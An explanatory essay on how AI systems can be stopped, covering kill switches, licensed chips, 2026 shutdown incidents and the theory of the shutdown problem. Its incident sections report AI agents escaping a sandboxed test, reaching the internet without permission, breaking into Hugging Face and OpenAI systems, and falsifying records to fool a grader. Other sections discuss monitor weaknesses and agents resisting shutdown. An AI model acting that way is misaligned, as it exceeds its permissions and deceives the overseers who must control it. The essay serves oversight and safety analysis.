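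Someone must have the authority to use these measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC's May advice told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. Knight Capital had not done this for its trading router. The August advice also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching.

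### Stopping the model for every customer

If the fault is in the model, stopping one company's agent leaves the model's other customers exposed. The developer can block all requests to the model, which should be quick on its own servers. Many developers also offer their models through other firms' cloud services, and those firms would have to block requests too.

Closing an AI developer's public service does not necessarily stop the developer's own agents. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI's research models, while OpenAI's products kept working normally.

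Refusing all requests also stops useful work, including the supplier payments. It might also stop a hospital's appointment system or a bank's fraud checks if they depend on the same model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT should make the decision to shut down. The vendor is more likely to see a fault that affects everyone, but the customer knows what a shutdown will break. A customer can prepare by keeping a manual procedure or a second model, although a second model with the same weakness would help little.

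Cutting the power to a data centre stops its computers almost at once if the operator also disconnects the backup supply. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, so unlike fail-safe machines, they do not stop when mains power fails. The model may also be running elsewhere. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and a service may move its work automatically when one site fails.

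Computers are easier to shut down than a reactor in one respect. They produce no decay heat, so a data centre needs no emergency cooling after its power is cut. But cutting the power would also disable the site's monitoring and logging, which investigators need to find out what the agent did. The model weights remain on the disks, so anyone who restores the power can run the model again.

### Copies outside the developer's control

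A developer can switch off only the copies it controls. Some customers hold the model's weights and run it on their own computers. Thieves or careless employees may leak the weights, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. If the payment company runs its agent on such a copy, the company can stop the agent but the developer cannot.

An AI model can be copied quickly. A model with 70 billion weights, the numbers it learns in training, fills 140 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 19 minutes. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

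Developers also cannot build a dependable off switch into the weights. The program that runs the model could require the developer's permission each time it starts, but anyone who holds the weights can run them with a program that doesn't. WannaCry's kill switch had the same weakness. A developer that releases weights openly can use its own off switch only before publication.

Running a large model is harder than copying it, because running it takes expensive AI chips and a lot of electricity. This gives governments a possible point of control even when they do not know who has the weights.

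### Chips that need a licence

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed using that point of control. Each high-end data-centre chip would contain a security module that checks for an up-to-date operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the module would block the chip if the licence wasn't renewed.

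This design is fail-safe because a chip that receives no signal eventually stops. If shutdown instead relied on a remote "off" command, a chip's owner could keep it running by disconnecting it from the internet.

The length of the licence determines how quickly chips stop. Suppose licences last 30 days and expire at different times. If the regulator refuses all renewals, a chip keeps working for 15 days on average, which is much too slow for an emergency. With one-day licences, the average falls to 12 hours. But if chips can renew only when a licence expires, a six-hour breakdown of the licensing service would stop a quarter of the chips with one-day licences, compared with less than 1 per cent of those with 30-day licences.

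CNAS was thinking mainly of export controls, where a delay of days matters less. A licence could disable smuggled chips or enforce a future agreement on training large models. To use a licence to stop one dangerous model, a regulator would need to know which chips were running it, or else disable many chips that were not.

The technology partly exists. CNAS notes that phones and some AI chips already contain modules that block unapproved software, but makers seldom design these to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add adequate protection. For years afterwards, a licence would cover only part of the world's computing power, because many chips in use would lack the module.

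Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a company blog post that a switch outside the owner's control is a permanent weakness in the hardware that hackers and hostile states would try to use. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the authorities built-in access and that researchers soon found to be flawed. He did not object to software that lets owners locate or disable their own devices.

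Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because China's internet regulator had just questioned the company about possible back doors in chips it sold there. Its technical point still has merit. Anyone who took over the licensing service could stop data centres in many countries, much as the maker of solar inverters could stop equipment in people's homes. A thief who stole the key that signs licences could keep forbidden chips running.

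CNAS had already argued that licences require neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door. This addresses the worry about spying better than the worry about sabotage, because the issuer can refuse even an openly documented licence. CNAS (2024) later acknowledged that hardware controls have "both desirable and undesirable possibilities". Dividing the signing key among several organisations would make it harder to steal or misuse, but would also slow emergency decisions.

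### RAND's assessment of last resorts

If a dangerous AI system had already spread around the world, nobody could rely on one company's switch to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that the AI could survive without human maintainers and that there was an imminent threat of catastrophe.

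One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better shielded buildings.

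Vermeer estimates that each detonation would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres at more than three-quarters of full strength. Reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to computers, depriving people of electricity they need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike.

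Shutting down the internet would hinder an AI that was copying itself or coordinating its copies. Governments could try to do this by interfering with the system that routes traffic or the one that translates web addresses, or by disconnecting cables and equipment. Vermeer thinks a shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and probably leave parts of the network working. Shutting down the internet would also block the remote commands that companies use to stop their own agents.

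His last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. Some, which he calls digital vermin, would spread through networks and compete with it for computing power, while others would hunt it down. Nobody knows whether these tools would work against a sophisticated system, and they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective in this situation, and that governments need to plan together beforehand. He acknowledges that his scope is narrow. He left out network separation and cutting power to data centres because they are local measures, although he thinks such measures are probably critical to an overall strategy. His findings are therefore a reason to stop a dangerous system before it spreads, but they do not show that a developer would fail to do so.

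### Whether a reliable stop is practicable

The Indian Express (2026) reports that most experts consider an AI kill switch unrealistic, though it cites no survey. The reasons it gives include the number of data centres, their backup systems, the services that depend on AI, and the danger that hackers would take over the switch. It adds that groups of AI agents might work together to disable the switch.

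Jason Rebholz, head of the security firm Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. But he also advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. The NCSC expects an organisation to be able to halt its own agents immediately. The company running the payment agent can realistically meet that demand, because it controls four of the six layers and can test each of them.

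Several layers can still fail together from a common cause. Suppose that ending the program, blocking its credentials and cutting its network access each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 per cent of attempts. But if one administrator's account controls all three, and there is a 2 per cent chance that an intruder or the agent itself has taken over that account, the chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1 per cent. Most of that risk would disappear if the bank could block the agent through a separate account.

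Critics have a stronger case about detection. Anthropic tested its automatic monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten. Real attacks may be easier or harder to spot, but a shutdown that depends on an alert is no more reliable than the monitoring that triggers it. Expiring credentials and payment limits restrict the damage even when nobody has noticed the attack.

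A company can partly test its own switches by giving the agent fake invoices and a dummy bank, using each switch in turn, and counting the payments that still arrive. Like a valve test, this would cover ordinary faults. To learn about an agent that resists, testers would also have to let it try to get around the controls in an environment where failure does no harm.

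## AI systems that were stopped in 2026

Developers halted some of the most capable AI systems several times in 2026, and the dates they published let readers calculate how long each stop took. In June, a US government order led one developer to withdraw two models from all its customers. In July, AI agents attacked an outside company for two days, and their developer took another week to identify the agents as its own.

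### A government order in June

The American developer Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. The directive required it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer the same day. Its other models kept working.

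The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as reported in CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no way to tell American users from foreign ones, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a business law site.

The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion. If the company was right, the order resembled a spurious trip. If the government had better evidence, the stop came late, because the public was already using the model. Nobody has said what harm the government expected or how soon, so we can't tell whether the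 stop came in time to prevent it.

British customers lost both models without warning. Running them in a British data centre would not have protected customers, because a developer can shut down a service there from abroad. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, without owing its customers anything. Mondaq's analysis describes an accountancy firm that relies on an AI agent to take on new clients. The firm might cope without it for a few days, but losing it for weeks could be disastrous. Anthropic restored access after about 18 days, long enough to hurt such a firm unless it had switched to another model.

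This was an easy test of whether an AI system can be stopped, because Anthropic controlled the service, knew what to switch off and had no reason to expect the models to resist. It could close public access within a day, but it could not limit the stop to the people the order covered. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a fair and transparent legal process for it, and that members of Congress proposed a law on shutdown orders the following month.

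### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began inside OpenAI, during a test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. They then looked for help with the test by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

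Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The entries for 12 and 13 July come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
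| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test. They decide that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage, find signs of an intruder in an internal service and take the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face for the first time. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents suddenly stop running. |
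| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the model mainly responsible. |

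The alert came 8 days and 7 hours after the first theft of data, and staff took another five and a half hours to start stopping the tests. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Detection alone took at least 15 times as long as this most damaging part of the attack, so even an instant off switch at OpenAI would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

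Even the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had turned to by then, rather than Hugging Face. The investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own incident, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same intruder. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Without that exchange, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done.

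In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and keys. The agents were still extending their access while staff worked out what the alert meant. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

A developer can switch off a model completely only if it knows everywhere the model is running. Once OpenAI staff decided to act, they could stop individual tests, but they needed much longer to stop all use of the model. OpenAI blocked new runs of the hacking test by 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. OpenAI then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

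### Who ended the attack

OpenAI's response cannot have ended the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it while it was happening. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of these agents stopped at once, including all the most important coordinators. They had not been discussing a deadline, so METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but it could not establish why. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

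METR reports that one of the remaining agents decided to wait when its access stopped working, and another told the others that its login was no longer valid. These reactions are mild, but they are weak evidence about how the agents would respond to an off switch, because Hugging Face had only taken away a tool they were using. Nobody had told them to stop or tried to shut them down.

### Early warnings

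OpenAI had three chances to prevent the attack. The first came in late May, about six weeks before the attack, when a team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the correct test. They also found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call still advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings during this period and failed to act on others. Stopping the internal test would have delayed some research, but no customer depended on it.

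The third chance was the outage of early July, when OpenAI did pause its cybersecurity tests. Staff blocked the weakness they had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI had stopped the tests in time but restarted them before it understood what was wrong. Staff at the Salem reactor made a similar mistake in 1983, when they shut it down in time but restarted it without noticing that the breakers had failed.

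### Incidents found months later

Some incidents took much longer to discover. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI knew about it in August. Judging by the months alone, the delay was between one and three months.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports two in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. In the other, agents found keys that give software developers access to Department of Education data, but gathered only information that was already public. The harm seems to have been small in both cases.

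By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was conducting a broad review of past activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such a review can help victims secure their systems, but it comes too late to stop the agents. The review also shows that the delay at Hugging Face was not the only such lapse.

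### Faster alerts

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company used it on many training runs and most internal programming work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools during testing or reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores).

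When the monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the responders must pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June the staff on call kept the test running because they saw no need to stop it.

That rule still depends on someone responding to the alert. OpenAI is building a system to end a test if nobody responds. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases, which would remove the half-hour for checking, but every false alarm would then interrupt work. OpenAI can accept more false alarms in an internal test than in a service its customers depend on.

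OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The timeline makes this plausible, because agents had been online without permission for three days by then. Even a day's warning would have left 23 hours to stop the tests, allowing an hour for notification and checking.

However, OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same incident in hindsight is a much easier test than catching a new one. The claim also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which they did not do in June.

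### A central off switch

In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room to stop AI models faster. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each research task has its own identifier. Before the model produces an answer, the software that runs it must request permission from Control Room. Control Room blocks the request if a person or a monitoring model has stopped the task.

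The model should stop producing output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. The delay occurs because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking it again for every answer. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

| Step | July incident | OpenAI's later system |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days 7 hours from the first theft of data to the alert | Staff notified within 30 minutes of the monitor finding a problem (a goal) |
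| Decision | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert to the first stops | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, for the most severe alerts |
| Stopping | 10 days from the first stops until the last known version was off | Up to 35 seconds for a task |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The new detection time starts only when the monitor detects a problem, so it excludes missed problems and any delay before detection. Stopping one identified task is also easier than finding every version of a model. OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, which addresses the kind of gap it found on 29 July.

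Control Room is fail-safe. If it breaks down or an attacker disrupts it, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it recovers. In November this applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. An attacker could use this to halt OpenAI's research, but losing research time does little harm compared with letting a dangerous agent continue. The same design would be harder to justify for a model that hospitals or banks depend on.

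### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence about the July incident comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present its response favourably. METR's review is the main independent check. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had thought and done.

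METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the review, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The researchers had so much material to review that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The review supports OpenAI's account of when the attack happened and how the agents used a message board to coordinate it. It covers events only up to 13 July and leaves out OpenAI's investigation and repairs, so OpenAI is the only source for the times of the alert and the first stops on 19 July. OpenAI's disclosures of those times and of its 27 June decision are reasonably credible because they reflect badly on the company. Its claims about the new monitor and Control Room make it look better, so outside testing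 matters more for them.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automatic marking system, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. But a safety monitor reads the same kind of record, so an agent that can falsify it might also mislead the monitor.

Monitoring can miss misbehaviour in other ways too. In October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its public products, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

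### Pauses in training

OpenAI also paused training twice to repair its safeguards. On 18 August, it said it had halted some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause affected reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

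Despite the repairs, the barriers around a research model failed again in September, when the model exploited an error in OpenAI's settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and The Insider reports that a monitor caught it. By OpenAI's account, then, the new monitoring worked in a real case.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time. News reports differ on the reason. Condon places the decision hours after the 25 September disclosure about government websites, while The Straits Times links it to the model that got online. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September. That was before the disclosure, which fits the second explanation better.

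During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. Some reached the internet through software flaws and faulty settings that nobody had noticed. OpenAI fixed these, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training without internet access. It said the agents had found no trivial way to get online while hiding from the monitors. This was a better basis for restarting than the early July repairs, because OpenAI had tested whether agents could still get out. The company expects to need further pauses as its models improve.

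On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model gains its basic abilities. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The company wanted more time to improve its safeguards, and said it had already fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

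Smaller research projects continue during the postponement and will make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in notes described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The postponement was still in force on 3 December, and Anthropic had promised to extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory in January.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model (one of its most advanced) to help build the next. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors. The wait postpones one use of a model that could become dangerous, giving staff two weeks to find a problem before the model can influence its successor. It does not make detection or shutdown faster.

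## The theory of whether an AI system would accept being switched off

Developers who stopped AI models in 2026 cut them off from outside and did not need the models to cooperate. Theorists study a harder case, in which the system can interfere with its own off switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no information that people can switch it off and could not stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. If an agent can disable the switch, copy itself to another server or talk its operators out of pressing the button, the outcome also depends on what the agent prefers.

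The theory assumes only that an agent acts as if it ranked the possible outcomes. "Prefers" describes this behavior, whether or not the agent has anything like wishes.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing a powerful agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be trivial, because an agent that does nothing never resists. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues posed the problem earlier in *Corrigibility* (2015) and also required that any new agents the agent builds shut down when somebody presses the button.

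Most goals give an agent some reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down once somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the wrong reward gives the agent an incentive to tamper. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agent values its normal work at 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the button. By tampering, the agent can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9.

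| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | **15.3** |

The agent chooses the highest figure in each row. It resists shutdown if the reward for shutdown is too low and seeks it if the reward is too high. Seeking shutdown can be dangerous too, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm so that people press it.

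Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends building agents whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would work as a tripwire, because if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Goldstein and Robinson consider the risk of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

A reward of exactly 10 works in the table, but the value of continuing changes as the agent succeeds or fails at its work. A method called utility indifference therefore keeps adjusting the reward so that shutting down is always worth as much as the agent expects from continuing. Soares and colleagues show that such an agent shuts down and will not give anything up to change the chance that the button is pressed. But it plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which has two bad effects.

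The first concerns anything the agent builds. If it writes control software for construction machinery, it will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the adjusted reward makes up for whatever the agent would lose by leaving them running.

The second problem appears in a bet on a coin, where the agent gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it expects 10. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which pays 10, and the adjusted reward pays the same amount after a press. The agent therefore has a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues found no reward rule that met all their requirements.

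### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose making the machine unsure of its goal. Their machine tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what the human wants. It can act at once without asking the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off.

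Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

A human who always judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The machine gains 2 by deferring because the human prevents the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The machine therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even when it is fairly confident that the action is good.

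Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 when e is greater than 2/11, or about 0.18. If the human errs more often than that, the machine does better by bypassing the switch.

The more confident the machine is, the less human error it tolerates. If it is 99% sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it bypasses the human once the error rate e exceeds about 0.02. HSE's planning figure for plant operators, one error in ten, would be low enough for the first machine but five times too high for this one. A completely certain machine would defer only to a human who never makes mistakes.

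A machine is sometimes right to ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making every machine extremely unsure of what people want, because such a machine is not much use. The researchers found that this loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

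The model also covers only a single decision, and the human's response is the machine's only source of information about what the human wants. If the machine could learn this in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version of the game in which each side may know things the other doesn't. It shows that giving either side more information can make the machine defer to the human more or less often.

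### Neth's objections

The guarantee in the off-switch game resembles a well-known theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that this theorem holds only for agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an agent sometimes does better by its own standards if it avoids evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines must approximate it, and an agent that allows for mistakes in its own updating can have a reason to refuse free information.

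Neth's second objection applies even to a perfect reasoner. An assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. Her answer could mislead him because she is lying or mistaken about what she wants, or because he mishears her.

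Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer even if it were free to ignore it. Deferring is a stronger commitment than listening because it binds Rob to the answer. This difference doesn't show up in the off-switch game because the human in it never sends a misleading signal.

One reply is that a machine should not obey a signal it has good reason to think is wrong. Neth accepts this if the machine's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. An off switch is also most valuable when those beliefs are badly wrong, and a confidently wrong machine is the most likely to treat a press of the switch as a mistake.

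### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks what follows from much weaker assumptions. The agent in his First Theorem can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. An agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will reliably try to cause one, if six assumptions hold:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
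- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.
- Shifting probability between two outcomes it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.

In the proof, tampering does not matter in itself, so all three actions lead to the same two outcomes, running or shut down, with different probabilities. The agent picks the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

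This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but the Second Theorem shows why a useful agent is unlikely to lack one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, which makes 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. Between two lives of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, it can be neutral about at most 6 of the pairs. For example, if it considers a short life with 3 facts as good as a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 to that long life.

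Tampering usually takes time or other resources, and the Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes give these up in order to tamper. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and does not care about an empty period just before shutdown. It will give up the 50 facts if that prevents a shutdown and lets it discover the 101. An agent with no patience would not make this trade, but it would be bad at any work that takes time to produce results.

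To get around Thornley's theorems, designers need an assumption they can safely break. They could train an agent to dislike tampering, which would break the third one. Thornley doubts that designers could rely on this, because trainers can only penalise the methods of tampering they think of. The agent might learn to avoid those methods but still build a decoy button or give its operators misleading arguments. It might also tamper if an unusually large gain outweighed its dislike.

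### Agents that do not rank long and short lives

Thornley prefers to reject the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. People often can't. For example, someone may be unable to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, even if the lawyer's salary rises slightly. If that person considered the two careers exactly equal, any raise would settle the choice.

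One proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers 5 coins to 4 when both lives are short or both are long, but has no preference between any short life and any long one.

An example with invented figures shows how this could discourage resistance. An agent will collect 2 coins if it has a short life and 5 if it has a long one, and both are equally likely. It can give up one coin to resist shutdown, which raises the chance of a long life to 90 per cent. An ordinary agent resists, because doing so raises its average from 3.5 coins to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. An agent that compares only lives of the same length does not resist, because it would get 1 coin instead of 2 in a short life and 4 instead of 5 in a long one.

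*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents this way in small simulated mazes. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently whatever length of life they chose, and for choosing between the lengths at random. The agents came close to the best possible score on both. But the method has a gap, because an agent that picks its length of life at random will delay its shutdown about half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so.

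*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for agents that can't rank all their options. It combines this idea with the uncertainty of the off-switch game by treating shutdown as a special case of a problem in which a machine learns how to assist a human.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad doubts that this line of argument gives us reason to expect an AI catastrophe. He asks a narrower question than Thornley does, namely whether it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues that nobody has shown that it is.

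The coffee argument shows only that staying on helps an agent achieve one goal. The agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that could outweigh fetching the coffee. Concluding that it would resist being switched off requires further premises about its goals and how much weight each carries. It is even harder to conclude that the agent would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals it might have.

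Thorstad objects to Thornley's First Theorem by distinguishing what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once it has been asked to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request can change what an agent expects to happen, because it is evidence that carrying on may be very harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike tampering after a request even if it is otherwise indifferent to it, which violates the third assumption.

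Thorstad also criticises a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's behaviour during training. For each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct several equally likely goals that favour avoiding it, so they conclude that the agent is unlikely to accept shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. For example, someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because they haven't seen one before.

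Thorstad notes that some models have interfered with a shutdown in tests, but that clearer instructions removed the effect in a follow-up.

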